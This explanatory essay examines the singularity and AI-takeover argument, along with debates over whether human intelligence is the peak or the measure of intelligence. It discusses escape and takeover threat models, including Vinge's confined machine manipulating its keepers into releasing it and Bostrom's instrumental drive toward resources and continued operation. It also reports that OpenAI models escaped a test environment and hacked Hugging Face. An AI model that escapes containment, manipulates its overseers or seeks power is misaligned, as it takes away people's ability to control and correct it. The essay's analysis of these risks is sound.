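# Will AI surpass human intelligence and take over? The singularity story and the case against its assumptions

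## What does the singularity story claim, and what does it assume?

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which machine intelligence improves so fast that humans can no longer predict or steer events. In popular books, films and news reports, machines usually overtake human intelligence, keep improving and end up in control of the world. The statistician I. J. Good set out the central argument in 1965. Science fiction writers, futurists and philosophers built on it, and in 2026 several leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies announced that the singularity had begun. Critics object that the story treats human intelligence as the highest form of intelligence or the standard for measuring it. They also argue that minds depend on bodies, habitats and societies as well as on computation. These objections apply to different parts of the story, so it helps to separate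 those parts first.

### How people tell the story

In rough outline, the popular story is that computers get steadily better until one is as clever as a person. Soon afterwards it is cleverer than any person, because it can work on its own design and isn't limited to the speed of a brain. Within years, or perhaps days, it is as far above humans as humans are above animals, and it controls the future. *Is This the Singularity?*, an October 2026 essay in the newsletter Telling the Future, opens in a similar way. It warns that people will soon "no longer be the most capable or intelligent actors", and connects the old prediction to the year's incidents, including an attack by hundreds of AI agents on Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models.

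People who tell the singularity story disagree about how it ends. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci described the possible endings as "either all hell breaking loose or the next glorious stage in human evolution" in an early attack on the story, published on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

### What each defender added

The argument behind the singularity story is more careful than the popular version, and it developed in stages. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent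 machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was hopeful about this prospect, and his paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, named the idea and did most to make it frightening. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) took the word from a remark by John von Neumann about the acceleration of ordinary technology and applied it to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also thought that people could not keep it confined.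 A person locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly would, over the years, find some "helpful advice" to give them that would incidentally lead to the person's release. Building strict rules into the machine would also fail, he argued, because the rules would make it less able and competition would favour machines without them. Vinge counted human extinction among the possible outcomes, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

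Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and inventor, brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and made it more optimistic. According to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), he expected people to escape the limits of their biological bodies by merging with computers through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. Vinge had already listed such interfaces among the routes to superhuman intelligence, but Kurzweil made the merger itself the expected outcome. If humans and computers merge, it is unclear who would be taking over from whom.

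The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) then set out the argument in *The Singularity* in steps that an opponent can challenge one by one. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, always "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, unwillingness to build such machines, or deliberate prevention. He supports the first step by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that a close enough emulation would behave as the brain does and so be AI.

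Chalmers was cautious about dates. He allowed centuries for the first step, human-level AI, said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, and put its chance before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Pigliucci, reporting on a talk, took the argument to start from the growth of computing power, but the published paper does not depend on that growth. In it, Chalmers calls hardware trends a poor guide because the main obstacle is finding the right algorithms.

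Chalmers's argument ends with the existence of superintelligence and leaves open what a superintelligence would do. His quotation of Good also stops just before the condition about docility. A 2012 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, *the singularity overview and framework*, criticized Chalmers for not clearly explaining why the singularity might threaten humanity's existence. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) offered an explanation. Bostrom, also a philosopher, defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), and that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation (instrumental convergence). On this account, a machine could be dangerous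 without hating anyone, simply because people got in the way of its aims.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), attributed the danger to the way companies now make AI. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the training may leave it with drives that nobody chose and nobody can identify by examining its inner workings. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whereas Vinge had called extinction a possibility.

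### The five premises

Put together, these writings yield an argument with five premises.

1. Comparability: one can compare minds in intelligence, so that "more intelligent than a human" has a definite meaning.
2. Computation: computation alone can carry a machine past humans.
3. Acceleration: the machine then improves itself, or its successors, at an accelerating rate.
4. Power: much greater intelligence brings the power to take control.
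5. Conflict: the machine would use that power against human wishes.

Not all defenders need these assumptions in such strong forms. Chalmers acknowledges that comparability is an assumption, which someone might reject by denying that any single property deserves the name "intelligence". He adopts it to keep the argument simple. Good's argument could assume less, since the skill that drives his explosion is designing machines. Chalmers also allows that an artificial mind might not be a computer in the ordinary sense. If brains use some process that no program can reproduce, engineers might build devices that use it too. Refuting "computation alone" therefore refutes the popular story but not Chalmers's version. He also measures intelligence by behaviour, which sets aside the question of whether such a machine would really understand anything. He argues that systems with superintelligent outputs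 would transform the world whatever was going on inside them.

A clever machine leads to a singularity only if progress accelerates. Good thought this acceleration would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could outdo its designers, though critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad doubt that the gains would keep compounding. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", and either could happen without the other. In a speed explosion, the machines that design new hardware run on ever faster hardware themselves, so they produce each generation sooner.

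Much of the dispute over comparability and computation uses a vocabulary from philosophy, psychology and biology.

| Term | Meaning | Premise in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model of intelligence | The view that all minds can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent on one scale | Comparability |
| Intelligence realism | The view that intelligence is one universal capacity | Comparability |
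| Intelligence pluralism | The view that intelligence is many capacities tied to their contexts | Comparability |
| Functionalism | The view that what a mind's states do makes it the mind it is, so that different materials could carry the same mind | Computation |
| Embodiment | Having a body through which a system senses, acts and feels the world's effects; in stronger versions, a living body that must maintain itself | Computation |
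| Grounding | The connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they are about | Computation |
| Affordance | A possibility for action that something offers a particular agent, as a chair offers sitting to a person | Computation |
| Autopoiesis | The continual self-production by which a living thing makes and maintains its own parts and boundary | Computation, conflict |

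The word "embodiment" can mislead in older texts. Good had "little doubt" that memory and meaning would need embodiment in an ultraintelligent machine, but he meant that they must take some physical form inside it, as they do in groups of nerve cells, not that the machine needs a living body.

### What a takeover strictly needs

Here, a takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. This requires AI systems powerful enough to keep control, and a conflict between what they do with that power and what people want. The argument's other claims can be weaker than in the popular story, or dropped.

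A takeover would not require a general ranking of minds. Machines would only have to outdo people, and the organisations people form, at the skills that would decide a struggle for control, perhaps breaking into computers, persuasion or long-range planning, and they could be poor at much else. They would not have to do this by computation alone, since a machine with a robot body or exotic hardware would be no less of a threat. They would not need an intelligence explosion either. Decades of ordinary progress might bring machines to the same point, or a very large number of systems, each about as capable as a person, might reach it by working together.

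Even the power premise assumes more than a takeover requires, because people could give the power away. In November 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, rejected the idea of gradually handing control to AI. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he said preventing such a handover would mean reckoning with competitive pressure and with both accidental and intentional transfers of control. A handover would not be a takeover as defined here while people still approved of it, but it would become one if they wanted control back and could not get it.

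One can also imagine an explosion without a takeover, as with Good's docile machine or Kurzweil's merger. In a third case, the machines obey, and whoever commands them gains power over everyone else. A group that included Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, considered such cases in a paper on the automation of AI research. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the group distinguished three dangers in a sudden acceleration. Only one is a takeover by machines, in which powerful systems escape human control for good. The other two are that capabilities outrun society's ability to adapt and that a small lead grows into decisive dominance for one company or state.

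Refuting the acceleration premise would therefore rule out the singularity but leave a slow takeover possible. Even if Good was right about runaway improvement, takeover could still be unlikely if the conflict premise is false.

### Human peak and human standard

Critics often say the singularity story puts humans at the centre, which can mean it makes either of two assumptions. The human peak assumption is that human intelligence is the highest or most complete form of intelligence. The human standard assumption is that other minds should be measured by how well they do what humans do. A person can consistently accept the second and reject the first, just as someone can measure engines in horsepower without thinking horses are the strongest things on earth.

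Leading defenders of the story reject the peak assumption, as they must, since their argument requires that intelligence can exceed the human level. Chalmers thinks human processing is probably not even close to the limits set by physics. Vinge went further and distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-like mind running faster, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which differs in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. Humans might be in the same position relative to a strongly superhuman mind.

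The standard assumption is harder for defenders to disown. Good and Chalmers both define their machines by comparison with people, and so do the companies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad ability that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sets a higher bar. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he wants a system to show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. A defender can reply that the human level matters in practice because humans hold control now, so a machine would have to beat their abilities to take it. That reply justifies comparing machines with humans in a contest, but it gives no reason to think the comparison captures what intelligence is.

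### Has the singularity begun?

During 2026 the question moved from futurism into company announcements. Elon Musk said in January that the world had entered the singularity, and Altman agreed in July. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that it had begun on 1 January and that they had been running the business on that basis. Clark told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting that the singularity had begun in 2026. Hassabis says humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity", while Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

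These people do not all mean what Good meant. Chalmers noted three uses of the word "singularity". Loosely, it means any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results. Its core sense is Good's explosion, in which machines design better machines, and in its strictest sense speed and intelligence go to infinity. Much of the evidence offered in 2026 is for a singularity in the loose sense. Kahn reports that Stripe's evidence consisted of business statistics: the number of companies incorporating through one of its products more than doubled, and new sign-ups rose by half in a year. These figures are good evidence that people are using AI to start firms, but weak evidence of a mind greater than any human's, which Vinge called the essence of the singularity. Without such a mind, he expected only "a glut of technical riches".

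Clark (2026) makes a better case in *Import AI 477*, the published text of his lecture. He says there is "convincing evidence that it has now begun", and cites AI systems that contribute core insights to long-standing mathematical problems, help to design viruses and drugs, and operate laboratory equipment. He predicts that science as a whole will speed up until people struggle to keep pace. Yet Clark also signed the paper on automated research, which, according to InfoCom, treats an intelligence explosion as uncertain because limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating research completely, or diminishing returns could slow or stop it. The two positions are consistent only if "singularity" in the lecture means something short of an explosion already under way.

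Axios reported that, as of August, no AI laboratory had achieved full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can repeatedly help to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. AI systems had begun to automate parts of the work, but people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

Some prominent researchers think it is premature to talk even of human-level machines. In January Hassabis himself called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, and gave even odds of reaching it within the decade. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, holds that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never reach humanlike intelligence because they cannot predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. He and Musk clashed in November. On the 20th an Anthropic researcher, Levent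 Alpöge, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. Eight days later, *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) still described it as a claimed proof. On the 22nd Musk declared that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that robots cannot match an untrained eight-year-old. *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (El Cronista, 2026) points out that Musk's post named no model and gave no specific evidence.

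LeCun's examples are evidence against superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which covers virtually all domains of interest. They are weaker evidence against a takeover, because a machine might not need to be able to drive to take over. The executives were announcing a singularity, not a loss of control. Altman called it "hugely positive", but ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) notes that he said so days after OpenAI revealed that its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

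### What the public believes

Polls in the United States show widespread fear of AI, but their headline questions are more about survival and harm than control. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk. These add up to 63%, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports as "about two-thirds". The near-certain group is much smaller than readers might infer from the headline, and the survey took place while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the news.

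At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. People can be concerned about this without believing it will happen, and someone may fear extinction through an AI-designed virus without expecting machines to rule people. The closest question to one about takeover came from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September survey of 2,051 people. Most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but more worried about what other people would do with it. Quinnipiac's respondents had similar concerns. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

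## Is human intelligence the peak of intelligence, or the right measure of it?

Both the executives who announced the singularity in 2026 and the researchers who contradicted them compared machines with humans. They had a practical reason, since humans hold power now. The comparison also has a long history, which helps explain why "as intelligent as a human" sounds like a definite quantity.

### How humans became the measure

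Aristotle sorted living things by their powers. In his scheme, plants feed and reproduce, animals also perceive, and only humans reason. Medieval thinkers extended this into a ladder of nature that ran from stones through plants, animals and humans up to angels and God. Humans were well below the top, and only people who had stopped believing in angels and God came to rank humans highest. Angels were thought to be intellects without bodies, so the idea of a disembodied mind greater than any human one is much older than the computer.

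René Descartes treated abstract reason as the dividing line between humans and animals. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he granted that animals do some things better than people, but he compared them to a clock, which keeps better time than any person and has no mind. He called reason a universal instrument that could serve in every kind of situation. His contrast between the narrow skill of a mechanism and the general ability of a human survives in the phrase "artificial general intelligence".

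Charles Darwin argued in 1871 that human and animal minds differ in degree rather than in kind, a view that still allowed minds to be ranked from lower to higher. His cousin Francis Galton had already begun to turn that ranking into a scale. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he sorted people into lettered grades of natural ability and placed the cleverest dogs above the least able humans. In 1884 he opened a laboratory in London to measure visitors' eyesight, hearing, reaction times and grip strength, because he expected people with sharper senses to be more intelligent.

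In 1904, Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and also to be better at telling musical pitches apart. He explained the pattern by a single general factor, which he called *g*, and this became the central idea of mental testing. Spearman worked out *g* from the differences between people, so it doesn't reflect abilities that everyone has to the same degree. It therefore can't measure how far a human is above a chimpanzee or below a machine, even if a single scale for all minds exists.

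Researchers have judged machine intelligence against human intelligence since the early days of computing. Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He noticed that a machine might lose by being too good at arithmetic, so it would have to make deliberate mistakes to pass for a person. He also raised what he called a strong objection, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He replied that this need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. On his account, passing is good evidence of intelligence, but an intelligent machine could still fail.

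Five years later, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College and gave the new field its name. They described the problem of artificial intelligence as making a machine behave "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Their list of topics included self-improvement, ten years before Good's paper.

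### The standard in today's definitions of AGI

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on human intelligence testing. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues brought the two traditions together. They count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose humans as the reference because, in their view, humans are the only existing example of general intelligence.

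Their method comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which descends from Spearman's work and is based on statistical analysis of a century of mental tests. The theory puts general ability at the top, a set of broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities, weighted each at 10%, and described tasks for the narrow abilities within each one. They count a score of 100% as AGI. Some tasks are very easy for people, such as saying what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete or remembering the gist of a film. The tasks are not a fixed dataset, so anyone can check a system by hand.

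| Broad ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
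| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a profile that no healthy educated adult has. How much the zero lowers its overall score depends on how the marks are combined. In a plain average, excellent mathematics makes up for the missing memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the same domain scores but combines a range of averages, some of which give much more weight to weak domains, and GPT-5's score falls to about 24%.

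The scores are also old. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on the published scores in November. The scores show rapid progress between 2023 and 2025, but they are a poor guide to the AI systems of late 2026.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for specifying which humans it means and for building on tested methods. Many other definitions are vague about which humans "human-level" refers to, so people can move the standard as machines improve. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini project, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier.

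But the score measures how closely a system resembles a human profile, not how intelligent it is. A deaf mathematician would lose most of the marks for auditory processing without being any less intelligent. A machine that proved theorems beyond every living mathematician would still get only 10% for mathematics, because the scale has no marks above the adult level. The test also leaves out much of what humans do. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* gives the psychologists' full list of sixteen broad abilities, which includes smell, touch and control of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately excluded motor skills and touch to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Someone who thinks that minds depend on bodies would reject that division.

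The score has another gap as a measure of takeover risk, because the definition does not require a system to act on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticizes it for not making clear whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system that does nothing until asked could therefore count as AGI, while one that scores well below 100% could act for weeks without supervision.

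### An inflated picture of human performance

Even someone who accepts humans as the standard has to describe human performance accurately. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that scientists who compare humans with animals often fail to do this. Comparative psychologists had long guarded against anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in animals on little evidence. Their main safeguard was a rule from C. Lloyd Morgan, a founder of the field, against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough. Buckner thought this left them open to the opposite bias.

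He called it "anthropofabulation", and it combines two errors. Researchers define a vague mental ability by the human level of it, so anything less does not count as having the ability. They also exaggerate how well humans usually perform. People routinely invent reasons for things they did on a whim and remember events that never happened, so the comparison overrates them.

His main example is theory of mind, the ability to understand what others see, know or want. Chimpanzees respond well to what a rival can see when they are competing, but largely fail in cooperative tasks. Some researchers take the competitive results as evidence of a limited theory of mind. Sceptics such as Daniel Povinelli reply that a genuine theory of mind means reasoning about mental states across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people do not rely on that ability in most everyday dealings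 with each other, so by Povinelli's definition most ordinary human social life would not involve theory of mind either.

Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who held that any explanation of a mental operation common to humans and animals should apply to both. In practice this means doubting human performance as much as animal performance, and giving the animals a comparable history of learning and support. The animals may still do badly. A definition that humans usually meet and animals fail is acceptable if it helps explain how both behave. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cautions that critiques of this kind rest on claims about what comparative psychologists believe and do, and that systematic evidence for those claims is scarce. It is therefore uncertain how common the bias is, though the theory of mind example shows how it works.

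Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, made the same charge against critics of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks. These critics said that the networks need too much data, fail on slightly altered images, cannot be understood from outside, and find ways to collect rewards without solving the task. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, for example, learned from over 160,000 recorded games and then played more than 100 million against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replied that people also learn from many more examples than common sense suggests, that human decisions are opaque too, and that humans are notorious for gaming rewards.

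He acknowledged that this defence has limits. He left open whether neural networks can grasp causes, combine ideas in new ways or carry what they learn into very different tasks, and he did not claim that they think as people do. He offers a rule for fair comparison. Yann LeCun's point that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, for instance, leaves out the 17 years the teenager has spent seeing and moving around. The rule helps defenders of the singularity story at least as much as its critics, because an inflated view of humans leads people to underrate machines.

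### What the chimpanzee memory experiments found

*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported that young chimpanzees remembered numerals better than human adults, which seemed to reverse the usual ranking. The researchers studied three mothers and their three young at Kyoto University. Five of the six animals had never worked with numerals. When the young were four, the researchers began teaching the mother-and-child pairs to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. About a year later they made the task harder. Once a chimpanzee touched the first numeral, white squares covered the rest, and the animal had to touch the squares in the right order from memory. With five numerals, a random guess has a 1 in 120 chance of being right.

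To compare chimpanzees with humans, Inoue and Matsuzawa showed five numerals for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before covering them. The shortest time is too brief to look around the screen. They tested nine university students, the chimpanzee Ai, and her son Ayumu, the best of the young chimpanzees. The students and Ai became less accurate as the time grew shorter, and Ai scored below the human average. Ayumu's accuracy hardly changed, and he did significantly better than the students at 430 and 210 milliseconds, but not at 650.

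The headline claim was about young chimpanzees in general, but in the timed test it rested on one exceptional animal, Ayumu. The chimpanzees also had much more practice than the students they were compared with. Each chimpanzee had ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student had one. Ayumu performed well from his first timed session, but he had already practised extensively on the version without a time limit. Collins, who had once repeated the claim, corrected it in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, citing the psychologists Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson, who pointed out the difference in practice in *Science* in 2010. They trained two students, who then clearly outperformed Ayumu. In an experiment published in 2009, two other people had matched his accuracy after practice.

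Two trained students are a small sample, but they are enough to refute the idea that no human can do what Ayumu did. The correction also follows from Buckner's own principle, since the chimpanzee's advantage disappeared once the learning histories were comparable. In a later study, *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, chimpanzees made more mistakes on longer sequences even when nothing covered the numerals, so errors in the memory task were not all failures of memory.

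Tetsuro Matsuzawa suggested that human ancestors might have traded this kind of quick visual memory for language and other abilities, according to Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*. The idea fits an evolutionary view that every species' strengths come with weaknesses, but the evidence for it weakened once trained people matched the chimpanzees. *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009) reports that chimpanzees did worse than humans at several other tasks, including imitation and matching things across the senses.

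Bats find their way by echoes, and computers hold more numbers in memory than any person could, so the case against a human peak does not depend on the chimpanzee Ayumu. The chimpanzee experiments show how easily a comparison between species can turn into a comparison between a trained subject and an untrained one.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public over whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, who was leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialized. One of his examples was chess, at which he said "We suck". Humans lack the memory that lets machines search through many lines of play.

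LeCun has also defended the claim by counting possible visual tasks. An early version of the count appears in AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, a transcribed interview from some years before. One optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off at a given moment, the brain receives a string of one million bits, which can take 2^1,000,000 forms, a number with about 301,000 digits. A simple visual task, such as saying whether a picture contains a certain pattern, assigns a yes or a no to every possible string. With two choices for each string, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks.

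In the transcript, LeCun gives the number of tasks as 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of strings. The number of tasks is 2^(2^1,000,000), which is far larger and makes his argument stronger. We can also roughly limit how many of these tasks a brain could perform. If it has 10^14 connections between nerve cells and each takes 32 bits to describe, the whole pattern takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits. A brain could then be set up in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) ways and perform at most that many tasks. The exponent in this limit has 16 digits, while the exponent in the total number of tasks has about 301,000, so a brain could perform only a negligible fraction of them.

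LeCun illustrated the point with a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in random order. The child, he said, would never learn to see as well as other people. Cells in the visual part of the brain connect mainly to their neighbours, which suits the world because neighbouring points in it tend to belong together. The scrambled fibres would carry the same information, but in a form the brain was not built to use.

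The count is sound, but nearly all of the 2^(2^1,000,000) tasks are patternless lists of answers that nobody would ever want. No machine could perform more than a negligible share of them either, since a computer with a billion times as many connections would only raise the smaller exponent from 16 digits to 25. So the argument refutes the claim that human brains are universal in this sense, but it doesn't show how much better than humans a machine could be at tasks that matter. Chess is better evidence for that, because people care about it and have practised it for centuries, and machines still play it far better than they do.

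Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from. He used "general" to mean that a system's basic design can, in theory, learn "anything computable given enough time and memory" and data. He said human brains and large AI models fit this definition and called them approximate Turing machines, after Turing's mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He found it remarkable that humans had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

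His distinction answers the counting argument, since nobody claims that a human can perform every possible visual task without help. But very simple devices can run any program given unlimited time and memory, so being general in this sense is not much of an achievement. Running any program is also easier than learning the right one from experience, and Hassabis's claim is about learning. His remark about inventing chess supports human generality better than the comparison with Turing machines does, because people invented chess with limited time and memory.

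By the end, Hassabis and LeCun disagreed less about facts than about whether to ignore limits of time and memory. Hassabis sets them aside, while LeCun thinks they determine what kind of intelligence humans have. Neither position rules out machines surpassing people. According to Columbia Engineering, LeCun has said that human-level machine intelligence is achievable, though he dislikes the term AGI.

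### A proposal to drop the human standard

LeCun and three colleagues turned his side of the argument into a proposal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made humans good at what mattered for survival, and that people mistake this range for generality because they cannot see their own blind spots. "Humans in general are bad at chess", they write, and even Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards.

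They reply to Hassabis and Elon Musk, who had backed him, that what a brain could do with unlimited resources is irrelevant. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, a real person has finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The paper then tests well-known definitions of AGI against three requirements: a definition should describe something feasible, be consistent, and allow people to measure progress. Definitions that demand competence at everything fail on feasibility. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Definitions based on human ability, such as the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, fail on consistency because they describe something specialized as general.

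In place of AGI, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect most progress to come from specialized systems, and cite AlphaFold, which made great advances in predicting protein structures because its designers concentrated on that problem.

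The proposal improves on AGI by measuring how fast a machine learns rather than how closely it resembles a person, but it still relies on a human standard. Half of the definition, "exceed humans at any task humans can do", uses humans as the benchmark, and usefulness, which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined, presumably means usefulness to people. Their abstract refers to "anything important" that humans can do, but their formal definition covers any human task, which is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI set. Measuring the speed of learning also requires someone to choose which skills to test, the same difficulty that they find in definitions based on performance.

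### How much room there is above humans

Leading defenders of the singularity story agree with LeCun that humans are not the peak, and some think humans may be close to the bottom of the relevant range. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom suggested that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He reasoned that if intelligence rose gradually over evolutionary history, civilization would begin soon after some species first became clever enough for it, and that too little time has passed since then for evolution to improve human brains much.

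That argument places humans among the least intelligent species that could build a civilization, but it does not show how much more intelligent a mind could be. Bostrom had separate reasons for thinking that the answer is a great deal. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerves at up to about 120 metres a second, while electronic systems can communicate at close to the speed of light. A brain must also fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a building. These figures make it very likely that physics allows faster and larger minds than human ones, but they do not show that such minds would have better ideas, which depends on how they work.

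Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay on AI and global risk that people tend to imagine intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a scale that covered all possible minds, he wrote, the two would be almost the same point, since all humans have nearly the same brain design. He inferred that AI might seem to make a sudden jump. Its progress would look unimpressive while it was below the human range, and then it would pass from idiot to genius in a short time.

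Chess is one place to check this prediction. In 1967 the program Mac Hack played in human tournaments at about the level of a modest club player. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years later, so programs took decades to cross the human range in chess. Yudkowsky was writing about general intelligence rather than one game, and a system that learned many skills at once might cross that range faster, but the chess record is a reason not to assume a sudden jump. His picture also assumes that all minds can be ranked on a single line, which many critics of the story reject.

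The physicist David Deutsch offered a more serious defence of something close to the idea that human intelligence is the peak. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. If so, a machine could think faster and remember more, but it could not have ideas that humans could never understand, and humans could use tools to extend their own speed and memory. This resembles Hassabis's view of the brain, and it would rule out the kind of mind Vinge called strongly superhuman. But Deutsch's argument is about what people could eventually understand, and in a contest over control, a group that needs a year to understand a plan may lose to a system that can carry it out in a day.

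### What follows for takeover

If humans are not the peak of intelligence, the power premise of the takeover argument is easier to defend. Someone who thinks no mind could greatly surpass the best human minds can expect a hostile machine to be, at worst, like a brilliant criminal, whom other people might catch. Without that ceiling, there is no obvious limit on how far a machine could outmatch people.

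Rejecting humans as the standard is no more reassuring. A machine could have the few skills needed for a takeover while its overall mix of abilities was still far from human, so it could be dangerous before it reached AGI, the point at which governments and companies may expect the danger to begin. OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in 2026 while prominent researchers were still arguing about whether human-level AI was years away. A score that weights memory for films and skill at mathematics equally, and gives no credit for exceeding people at either, is a poor way to detect such a danger early.

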